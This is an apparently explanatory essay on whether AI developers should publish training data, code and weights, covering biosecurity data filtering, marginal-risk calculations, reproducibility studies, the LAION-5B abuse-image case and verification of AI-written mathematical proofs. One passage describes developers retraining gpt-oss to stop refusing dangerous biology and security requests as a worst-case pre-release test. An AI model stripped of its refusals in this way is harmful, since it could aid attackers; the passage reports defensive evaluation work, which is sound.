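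Removing only part of the data may achieve little. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on about half as much of several biology datasets as it had used for an earlier model, o4-mini. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the two models did about equally well on biology tests after extra training had stopped both from refusing to answer. One possible explanation is that a model can learn most of what is in a large body of text from half of it. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison is less controlled than the one for ESM3.

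Casper and colleagues conclude from this and other studies that filtering can limit a model's knowledge of a whole scientific field but has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as rudeness. They add that it is hard to tell why one attempt worked and another failed because developers don't disclose the details of their filters.

Whether publishing a dataset adds to harm also depends on whether the data are available elsewhere. Scientific databases have held virus sequences for decades, and withholding another copy of public records would prevent very little. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose a scale of controls, called Biosecurity Data Levels, for a narrow set of newly created data. They acknowledge that the scale rests on the assumption that a model needs data closely related to a capability to acquire it. If models can generalise well enough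 from less specific data, the scale would need revision.

Withholding a small amount of data can also make it easier to publish everything else. Evo 2's weights, training code and training dataset were all public by the time *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) appeared in *Nature*. The developers had excluded the viral genomes from the dataset from the start, so they could release all the data they had used.

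### Calculating the marginal risk

The ESM3 and Evo 2 results concern what a model can do. A decision about release depends on the marginal risk, which a developer can write as a formula:

*marginal risk = (chance of harm with release − chance of harm without release) × size of the harm*

The formula assumes that an attack would do equal harm with or without release. If release would also make an attack more destructive, the developer has to multiply chance by harm separately for each case and then subtract.

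The following example uses invented numbers. A laboratory has a dataset that could help someone cause $1 billion of damage. The chance of that damage is 2 per cent a year if the laboratory publishes the dataset and 1 per cent if nobody outside has it. Withholding the dataset for a full year would therefore reduce the risk by 1 percentage point, or $10 million of expected damage.

But suppose others rebuild the dataset after nine months and publish their version. From then on, the risk is the same as if the laboratory had published its own. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the figures are as follows.

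| Decision (invented numbers) | Risk in the first nine months | Risk in the last three months | Risk over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 1.50% | 0.50% | 2.00% |
| Withhold, and others rebuild after nine months | 0.75% | 0.50% | 1.25% |

Withholding now averts 0.75 percentage points in that year, worth $7.5 million, and nothing in later years.

So far the example leaves out the people who would use the dataset to prevent harm, for instance by building a detector or a treatment. If the dataset let them lower the risk by 0.4 percentage points a year, withholding it for nine months would forgo three-quarters of that reduction, or 0.3 points. The net benefit of withholding would fall to 0.45 points, or $4.5 million. The laboratory would then have to compare that sum with the value of all the ordinary research the dataset would have made possible.

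If defenders could lower the risk by more than 1 point a year, publishing at once would be safer. In this example, the length of the delay affects how much is at stake but not which choice is better, because it limits what attackers and defenders lose in the same proportion. The proportion is no longer the same if attackers rebuild the dataset in secret, because defenders then go without it for the whole year. They lose 0.4 points, so the net benefit of withholding shrinks to 0.35.

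A real developer would have to estimate all of these numbers, and modest changes in them can reverse the answer. The nine-month delay is at least plausible. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, although those estimates are for general ability, not for any particular dataset.

People also disagree about whether the nine-month limit belongs in the calculation. Developers often argue that publishing does little harm because another laboratory will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher should disregard this and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If every laboratory reasoned that the others were about to publish, all of them would publish, even when all would prefer that nobody did. In the example, if every laboratory withheld the material, they might avert the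 full percentage point. Shevlane and Dafoe do take into account that attackers may rebuild the material themselves, since no agreement among researchers would prevent it. A single laboratory that cannot influence the others may still find the 0.75 figure more realistic.

### Code as a research artefact

AI researchers have usually published their code without weighing whether this could add to harm. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, explains the custom, drawing partly on 42 interviews with members of the field between 2019 and 2021. To the scientist who wrote it, training code is like a biologist's laboratory notebook, because it lets other people repeat the experiment. Similarly, the trained model is the best description of itself, and sharing it lets others confirm that it performs as the paper claims.

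Code and models are also working software that strangers can download and use. A photograph of a new beetle species only informs other scientists, but a published model can go straight into a product or an attack. Shevlane writes that AI systems have a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because people at first treat them as scientific knowledge and not as hazardous machines. Reviewers check whether papers have correct results and cite earlier work, standards that are poorly suited to deciding who should have a powerful tool.

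Shevlane analyses this using the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner's concept of a "knowledge-control regime", a set of rules or customs that determines who may see, use and pass on a piece of knowledge. Patents and military classification are examples. Under the customs of AI conferences, authors can demand credit for an idea but cannot control what others do with it. Someone who wants to limit dangerous uses therefore has to depart from normal publishing practice and give up some of the checks that come with it.

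This account helps explain why withholding code is contentious. The same file can be both the evidence for a scientific claim and a tool for misuse, so a developer who withholds it to prevent misuse also withholds the evidence. Shevlane's dissertation studies how researchers have responded to the risks and does not try to establish how large they are, so a developer cannot use it to support a particular hazard claim.

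### The comparison with computer security

Both sides in the GPT-2 debate borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI invoked responsible disclosure. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, used the comparison to defend releasing his team's language model immediately, arguing that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe examine whether the comparison between AI and computer security holds.

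They find that publishing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, for reasons specific to software. The software's maker can often write a patch within weeks, which removes the flaw completely and reaches many users through automatic updates. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives less protection.

Each of these conditions can fail elsewhere. In 2003 a computer-security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's whole lock system, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. The imbalance is even greater with nuclear weapons, because the design of a uranium-enrichment centrifuge helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

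Shevlane and Dafoe think that much AI misuse resembles the lock problem more than the software problem, because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and which no update can remove. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but it could require monitoring private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Telling the public to be suspicious can also do harm if people then stop believing true information.

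Defenders may gain less from publication than attackers do, because the defender is sometimes a large technology company whose own AI researchers could have made the published discovery without help. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They weigh only deliberate misuse against protection from it and leave out the other benefits of open science.

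The conclusion probably applies unevenly to AI, since some misuse targets software. If a model finds flaws in programs, the programs' makers can patch them, and much of the older argument for disclosure applies again. Shevlane and Dafoe also expect the balance to vary from case to case.

### Replies to the case for secrecy

Many critics reply that withholding material doesn't stop attackers who can easily rebuild it, and mainly inconveniences honest researchers. Grover's developers gave the ease of rebuilding as one reason for publishing their model, and the Brown students rebuilt GPT-2 partly to show how easy it was.

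Shevlane and Dafoe answer that attackers differ in ability. A government may be able to build whatever it wants, but many other groups have less skill and computing power, and a developer should consider all of them. They also point out that many people can rebuild a system from a published paper, but very few could have come up with the idea themselves. Once the paper is out, withholding the code therefore protects much less than withholding the paper would have.

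The objection that others could easily rebuild withheld material is strong for a dataset like GPT-2's, which anyone could approximate by collecting web pages. It is much weaker for measurements that took years of laboratory work, because programming skill and rented computers cannot replace the experiments. Developers should therefore explain how someone would rebuild what they withhold, and at what cost, and not just call it dangerous.

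Another reply is that warnings draw attention. Announcing that a file is too dangerous to publish reveals that it exists, suggests that the method works, and identifies a target for theft. Solaiman and colleagues traced forum discussion to press coverage of GPT-2. This is slight evidence that warnings attract attention, but it is not evidence that they lead to harm.

A warning can also help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that it is valuable when a weakness is hidden among many others, and redundant when the misuse is obvious. But attackers also learn the most from warnings about hidden weaknesses. A developer could avoid this problem by withholding the material without saying why, but then outsiders could not assess the reason.

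### Testing a hazard claim before release

Before publishing data or code, a developer can test much of the claim that doing so would be dangerous. To find out whether a dataset gives a model a dangerous capability, the developer can train two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without, and compare them, as ESM3's developers did. To measure how much training code helps, the developer could ask two similar teams to rebuild a model, give the code to only one, and record the time and money each spends. Testers could also attack a safeguard with and without access to the program that produced it. The developer would then compare the results with what public tools already allow.

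Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI ran a test of this general kind on the model's weights, rather than on data or code. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to do as well as possible at biology and computer-security tasks. The retrained model scored below OpenAI's closed o3 model overall, and at most slightly above existing open-weight models in biology. These results contributed to the company's decision to release gpt-oss.

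Outsiders usually cannot repeat such a test. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and they used OpenAI's own training methods and some unpublished biology datasets. One of their comparison models, a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, is not available to the public. Anyone can download gpt-oss and try a cheaper version of the experiment, but when a developer withholds a dataset, outsiders do not have the data to train on, and few could afford to train two large models even if they did.

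Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training as gpt-oss, and they note that this understates those models' worst-case capabilities. Equal training would probably have made the added risk of gpt-oss look smaller. The result also becomes outdated as other developers release better models.

Outside review can partly make up for this. Before releasing ESM3, its developers gave scientists access to the filtered model and a detailed risk report, and the scientists unanimously judged that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks. To have withheld data reviewed in a similar way, a developer would have to show it to the reviewers. Even the details of a test may be hazardous, because an attacker could use instructions for bringing out a model's worst behaviour. Wallace and colleagues described their procedure only in general terms and did not release the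 altered model.

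## What reproduction needs and what is lost without data and code

When a developer withholds data or code, how much other researchers lose depends on how they want to check the results. Some checks need everything the developer has, while others need only the finished model.

### Kinds of reproduction

Researchers use "reproduction" for several activities. The most literal is to run the original code on the original data and see whether it produces the same numbers. A more independent check is to write new code from the published description and run it on the same data. Researchers can also test the conclusion on new data, for instance by trying a tumour detector built with one hospital's scans on scans from another hospital. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), who work on social science, describe another variant, in which researchers keep the data but change reasonable choices in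 the analysis to see whether the conclusion holds.

| Kind of reproduction | What it needs | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the authors' code on their data | code and data | reported numbers that the code does not produce; missing files | any mistake in the code or data, which simply happens again |
| Rebuild from the description, with the same data | data and a detailed description | choices the authors did not report; results that depended on a bug | flaws in the data themselves |
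| Test the conclusion on new data | the model or the method, and new data | memorised test questions; leakage; results peculiar to one dataset | the reason for a failure |

Memorised test questions are a common problem with language models. If a test's questions and answers were in the training data, the model may score well from memory, and running the test again will give the same inflated score. Researchers who have the training data can search it for the questions. Without it, they can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls, but a lower score could also mean the new questions are harder.

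Leakage is the broader error of letting information from the test set into training, for example by putting one scan of a patient in the training set and another in the test set. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined political-science papers that claimed complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than older statistical methods. Using the papers' data and code, they found leakage, and the advantage disappeared once they corrected it. The description in a paper rarely reveals such a mistake, because authors who knew about it would have fixed it.

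Unreported choices cause a different problem. A team may try fifty settings and publish the best result without mentioning the other forty-nine. The released code usually contains only the best setting, so a reader would need the logs of the other attempts to see how much luck was involved. A bug is easier to find, but only if someone reads the code or rebuilds the method and gets a different answer.

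### The evidence from 30 highly cited papers

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to measure how much shared code and data help in reproducing results. They took the ten most cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight, including one on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because the work would have required new data or special hardware. They spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22, using the original code where it was public and writing their own where it was not. They did not contact the papers' authors.

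| What the authors had shared | Papers | Every completed experiment agreed | Some agreed | None agreed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team fully or partly reproduced 86 per cent of the papers that shared code and data and 33 per cent of those that shared only data. The study's paper-by-paper list labels a few results differently, but its counts of individual experiments fit these totals. The team attempted no papers that shared code without data, so the study offers no direct evidence on whether results can be reproduced when a developer publishes the training code but withholds a dangerous dataset.

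The percentages come from very few papers. By a standard statistical method, six successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate of about 49 to 97 per cent, and five out of 15 with a rate of about 15 to 58 per cent. The criterion for success was also generous. For one paper that shared code, the team completed only one experiment out of ten, but the paper counted as at least partly reproduced because that experiment's result agreed with the original.

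The comparison is observational, since nobody assigned authors at random to share their code. Careful researchers may be more likely both to share code and to get results that hold up. If so, the papers that now lack code would still be reproduced somewhat less often even if everyone shared. Such correlations can mislead. For example, the team reproduced all four papers that it noted had not specified the random numbers used in the experiment. Leaving out this information cannot have made the papers easier to reproduce. More likely, a reader only notices the omission when there is code to read.

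Other attempts have had quite different success rates. Gundersen and colleagues cite a study by Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5 per cent, rising to about 84 per cent when he could ask the authors questions. They also cite an attempt to reproduce eight language-processing papers with public code and data, which succeeded for only a quarter. Raff's result suggests that a developer who withholds code can make up for part of the loss by answering questions. OpenAI did not do this for the Brown University students who rebuilt GPT-2.

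Poorly described data hindered reproduction more than poorly described code. In five papers, the dataset the team found online did not match the authors' description, and in four, the authors had not explained how they divided the data for training and testing. The team reproduced none of these papers. Untidy or incomplete code was still useful if people could read it. If this holds more widely, a developer who cannot publish a dataset should at least document its exact version and how it was divided.

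### How much researchers now share

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Among experimental papers, the share with both public code and public data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024. They then estimated how many of the 2024 papers others could reproduce, using Gundersen's two rates:

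*(64% × 0.86) + (27% × 0.33) ≈ 64%*

The 27 per cent are papers with public data but no public code. The remaining 9 per cent used private datasets, and the calculation in effect counts them as impossible to reproduce. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain, and it is subject to all the doubts about the 22 papers it is based on. They counted code as public if a paper mentioned a link to it, without testing the link.

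Formal rules probably did little to increase sharing. Sharing was already increasing when NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019, and Coakley and colleagues found no sign that such checklists sped it up, though authors did begin to describe their hardware more often.

We also can't infer much about commercial models from the rise. In recent years, papers with an industry author have been documented at least as well as purely academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish fewer papers and choose the ones whose code no longer gives them an advantage. A company can share all the data and code for its conference papers while withholding them for its main product, and the Transparency Index suggests that most large developers disclose very little about their training data.

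### Reproducing 2,200 papers with AI agents

Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own, have made papers much easier to reproduce. The best agent tested in *PaperBench* (2025) scored 21.0 per cent on average when it tried to rebuild papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The following summer Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, invited the public to use their agents to try to reproduce every paper from that year's conference.

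The challenge ran for 19 days, and 1,221 people took part. Each agent read a paper, picked out its main claims, ran experiments and published a logbook of its work. Hugging Face's instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required them to attempt a reproduction even when the authors had released no code or data. A language model then marked each claim as verified, falsified, inconclusive or "toy", meaning the agent had tested only a much reduced version.

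Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports results for 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. The judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51 per cent of the papers, but only 266 papers, or 12 per cent, were reproduced in full. At least one claim was falsified or disputed in 23 per cent of the papers. Many of the inconclusive results came from missing materials or tests that were too small.

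The agents found some real errors. One paper contained a faulty theorem. In another, the mathematical objective in the code did not match the one the authors analysed, a mistake nobody could have found from the paper alone. Several authors confirmed the findings and began to correct their work. But Abid also reports that some of the supposed refutations were wrong.

The verdicts are a poor measure of how reliable the conference's papers are. Few participants could run large experiments, since Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of computing credit each to the first 750 people. If a paper used a closed commercial model as a component, the agent could replace it with a similar open one, and a success is then weak evidence about the original model. Some tests had almost no connection with the paper. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, checked a paper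 about recommending AI agents to users by having a language model solve five maths problems, though the logbook labelled the result as toy-scale.

The judge also assessed the evidence in each logbook, not the paper itself. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, who reported coming second, went through the public records and counted 405 claims that some logbooks had verified and others had falsified. This is one person's tally, but the claims came from 240 papers, close to the 242 with conflicting results in Abid's report. In one case, a participant tested a mathematical statement at the limit of its stated range and found that it failed. Another participant mostly tested values well inside the range and dismissed a failure close to the limit as slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks. People reviewed the prize winners' logbooks, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*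 (2026), but 6,816 logbooks were too many to review in the same way.

Agents appear more trustworthy when they point to specific lines of code that a person can look up. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code, then used a second pass to try to refute its findings. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the surviving findings and judged 1.7 per cent incorrect, or 10 per cent if trivial findings are included. This check does not show how many errors the agent missed.

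In the same audit, the agent could retrieve code for 87 of the 100 papers, but it found the code behind every result it traced in only 8 per cent of papers. Rerunning can go well when authors cooperate. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit of 74 figures and 59 tables in which agents regenerated the figures and people compared them with the originals. The reviewers considered every figure a good match if its run had finished within its computing budget.

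A person still has to judge whether a result is scientifically sound. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* summarises eight projects by OpenAI and academic partners in which agents finished well-defined programming tasks quickly but could not reliably tell whether their work was scientifically correct.

As reproduction gets easier, published code and data become more valuable because many more people can check them. An agent that can rebuild a method from a paper can also do so for an attacker, so keeping the code secret delays attackers less than it did in 2019.

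### The dispute over Google's breast-cancer system

In January 2020 researchers from Google and several hospitals and universities reported in *Nature* that an AI system could find breast cancer in X-ray images more accurately than radiologists. Compared with the doctors' original decisions, it reduced false alarms by 5.7 percentage points in American data and 1.2 in British data, and missed cancers by 9.4 and 2.7 points. The researchers described their method in words but did not release the code, saying it depended too much on Google's internal tools and hardware.

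That October, Benjamin Haibe-Kains, a cancer researcher in Toronto, and a large group of colleagues objected in the same journal. They argued that the description left out settings and processing steps that another team would need, and that without the code nobody could properly check the study or build on it. They accepted that privacy can prevent researchers from sharing patients' images, but they listed public tools that researchers already use to package and share complicated code.

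The Google team replied with more detail about its method and several reasons for its decision. It did not own the images. Other researchers could apply for access to the British ones, but the team's agreement with the American hospital did not allow sharing. The team also argued that such software is a medical device that needs regulatory approval, and that unrestricted access could endanger patients while the law on liability was unsettled. It added that weights can reveal information about the people in the training data, and that medical technology has to be commercially sustainable.

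These reasons apply to different parts of the release. Privacy is a strong reason to withhold the images and perhaps the weights, but not the training code, which contains no patient data. The regulatory argument is about using the finished system on patients, so it doesn't apply to training code, which can't diagnose anyone until someone trains a model with it. The main remaining reasons for withholding the code are commercial interest and the code's dependence on internal tools, and neither is a safety reason. The added detail did give other teams a better chance of rebuilding the system with their own images.

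Doctors most need to know whether such a system works on new patients, which can be tested without the training code. In March 2026 several of the same researchers published a multi-centre study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Such a study can test performance on new patients, but if the system does badly at one hospital, outsiders without the training data will find it hard to say why. Such secrecy does not seem unusual in the field. A small review, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis*, found that two of nine studies had shared their training and test data along with code and settings.

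### LAION-5B

The German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B in March 2022, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Users had to download the images themselves.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the LAION-5B dataset included images of child sexual abuse. Thiel's team could not legally look at such images, as the AI Incident Database explains, so they relied on perceptual hashing, which reduces an image to a short fingerprint that can be compared with those of known abuse images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) lists 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The real number was probably higher, because the team had examined only part of the dataset, according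 to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). Hashing also cannot detect abuse images that nobody has catalogued.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024 it published a corrected edition, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. Outsiders could not have forced such a correction on a private dataset, because they could not have searched it. A company with the same images in its own collection might never have looked for them, and the public would not have known.

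But publication had also spread the material. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. LAION could correct only its own copy. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group therefore asked people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have intermediaries clean them. The images were already on the web, but LAION put links to them into a collection that people copied automatically and in bulk.

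Nearly 21 months passed between the release of LAION-5B and Thiel's report. Outsiders can find problems in public data, but only if someone with the right tools and legal protection looks. 404 Media reported that discussions on LAION's chat server show its leaders knew such images might be in the data. Before publication, a child-protection organisation could have found many of them by checking the links against its fingerprints of known images, without anyone else downloading them. LAION-5B is therefore a better argument for outside inspection than for publishing a dataset that nobody has inspected.

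### What fully open models let outsiders check

In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released OLMo 3, a fully open language model, with its training data, code and checkpoints from each stage of training. Because the data is public, outsiders can search it for passages that match the model's answers word for word, which helps them see whether an answer repeats a document. They can also check whether the data contains a test's questions.

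Being able to search training data for test questions matters for research on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Many studies started from open-weight models whose training data was private. When a model improved on a maths test, outsiders could not tell whether the new training had taught it to reason or had prompted it to recall answers from its earlier training. With OLMo 3, researchers can search the earlier data for the questions and study the effect of reinforcement learning separately.

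Website owners can check a claim about the training data of Apertus, the Swiss model. Its developers say they removed pages from sites that had asked AI companies not to use them, even if the request came after the pages were collected. Because the data is published, owners can search it for their own pages. They couldn't check the same claim about a closed model, because its developer withholds the data.

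The process claim, that a model came from the stated data by the stated procedure, is much more expensive to check. Training Ai2's largest OLMo 3 model used 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors for about 56 days, or nearly 1.4 million processor-hours. At a rental price of $2 per processor-hour, that is roughly $2.75 million. The $20 credit in the ICML challenge would pay for ten processor-hours. Meta reported nearly 31 million processor-hours for its Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost about $62 million at the same price. Repeating that training would also require the training data, which Meta has not published.

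Even someone with the money to repeat the training run would not get an identical model. Small differences in hardware and software change the order and rounding of calculations, and the effects add up over a long run. The person repeating the run would have to compare test scores instead of weights, and decide how large a difference chance could explain. If the developer had made a false statement about a small part of the training data, the effect on the scores could easily fall within that margin.

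Most people therefore check a fully open model in parts. They can run the filtering code on a sample of documents, train a much smaller model on the same data, or restart training from one checkpoint and see whether the model moves towards the next. Researchers are also developing proofs of training, which would take less computation than repeating the whole run. If a developer publishes only the weights, nobody outside can do any of the partial checks, including those that need almost no computation.

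## Publishing the results of an unreleased model

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical proofs by a language model it had not released. Outsiders could not query the model or see its weights, training data or training code. They could still check many of the proofs, some of them by computer, but they had to rely on OpenAI for nearly all information about how the model had found them.

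### The releases from September to November 2026

OpenAI shared one result from an unreleased model in May and ten more in August, as it recounts in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 8 September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the model found a flow that does, starting from a fluid at rest with a smooth outside force acting on it. The case with an outside force is one of the official versions of the problem, but the result leaves open whether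 a flow can break down without one. About 10,000 agents worked on the proof at once, and the solution arrived 88 hours after the first agent started.

By 21 September OpenAI had claimed to have solved more than 100 long-standing problems, without saying which. On 6 October, after giving the model about 4,000 problems, it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. A day later it removed three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give a success rate, because one family can hold several consequences of a single discovery and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, as International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

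OpenAI announced further results on 26 October, including one on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between subatomic particles. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five outside physicists, who kept it private while they examined it. On 10 November they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of computer code that confirm the argument, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They released the written proof about a month after the announcement, following criticism of the delay.

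On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He announced this on his own website without Anthropic's involvement, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reported that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right. The Clay Institute considers a prize only after publication, general acceptance and at least two years of scrutiny. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

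### How a computer checks a proof

Many of these proofs exist in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. The author writes down definitions, uses them to state a theorem, and supplies a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from an axiom or from something already proved, and rejects the proof if any step does not. Translating an ordinary proof into this form is called formalisation. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just begun to offer to customers, formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours.

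A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number might be defined as even if it equals 2 × *k* for some whole number *k*. The proof takes two even numbers, 2 × *k* and 2 × *m*, and rewrites their sum as 2 × (*k* + *m*). The kernel confirms that the rules of arithmetic allow the rewriting and that *k* + *m* is a whole number. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis needs far more steps, but the kernel checks each one in the same way.

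Whether Lean accepts a proof depends only on the file, not on whether the model found the steps by insight, luck or copying. Readers therefore have to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on, but not the model or its developer, and other people can repeat the check on other machines. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this for the Riemann proof and had seen at least three more verifications by other mathematicians, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*.

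Outsiders can check few other kinds of AI output this way. A proposed drug, for example, still needs laboratory tests. Even in mathematics, Lean covered only part of OpenAI's October release. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal version soon after the release, and that none of the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew had one.

### What Lean cannot check

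Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written in code, which may not be the theorem the author announced. Suppose the definition of "even" allowed *k* to be a fraction. Every whole number would then count as even, and the proof about sums would still pass but would no longer be about even numbers. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the definitions, the statement and any extra assumptions.

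Reading the theorem's formal statement takes much less time than reading the whole proof, but the difficulty depends on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis takes few words to state once the zeta function has been defined. Experts should be able to confirm quickly that Alpöge's code states it correctly, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, which cites Scientific American. The existence of Yang–Mills theory is harder to state precisely because mathematicians must first decide which properties the theory must have in order to "exist".

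The five physicists judged that OpenAI's formal statement matched the existence part of the prize problem. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disagrees. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description of the problem rules out "weak existence" as a solution unless the author also proves further properties of the theory. A weak existence proof shows that some of a series of approximations approach a limit, but establishes little about the limit itself. Woit thinks OpenAI proved only weak existence. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, called the proof a "very important milestone", but that does not settle Woit's objection. Running Lean again would not settle it either, because the dispute is about whether the theorem meets the existence part of the problem.

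The formal proof can also differ from the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study of the Navier–Stokes release, published on 6 October by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge. The team found that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper, though Hansen believes the code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models might have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but the computer has not checked the written argument, and mathematicians reading it could spend months on a step that does not work.

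People can learn very little from a proof that passes checking. The physicists on the Yang–Mills committee said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof they had examined. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague found one of the October manuscripts, on a favourite problem of his, unintelligible. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard that month recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding the work, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

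### Where a result came from

A theorem can be true even when the account of its discovery is false. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, replied that he marks a problem "open" when he personally knows of no solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed. The mathematics was sound, so checking it with the proof checker Lean would not have revealed the mistake.

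Claims that a model worked alone are also hard to assess without seeing the prompts. OpenAI describes a good deal of human direction in its work on Navier–Stokes. Its staff chose the problems and gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents. When one group solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. The model apparently wrote the proof, but outsiders cannot tell how much these interventions helped.

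The claim of autonomy is stronger for the October manuscripts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of them came from one agent answering one prompt. Only OpenAI can confirm this while the model stays private. Alpöge claimed less for Claude, saying that he had steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude had then outpaced him near the end.

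The Navier–Stokes announcement also started a dispute over priority. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent about a year on related equations, using language models and building on a method of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American reported that on 15 August they proved that a fluid obeying the Euler equations can break down when a smooth force acts on it. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later connected with their work. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had followed the same route as he and Alpöge had, but he did not claim to know whether the company had used their data.

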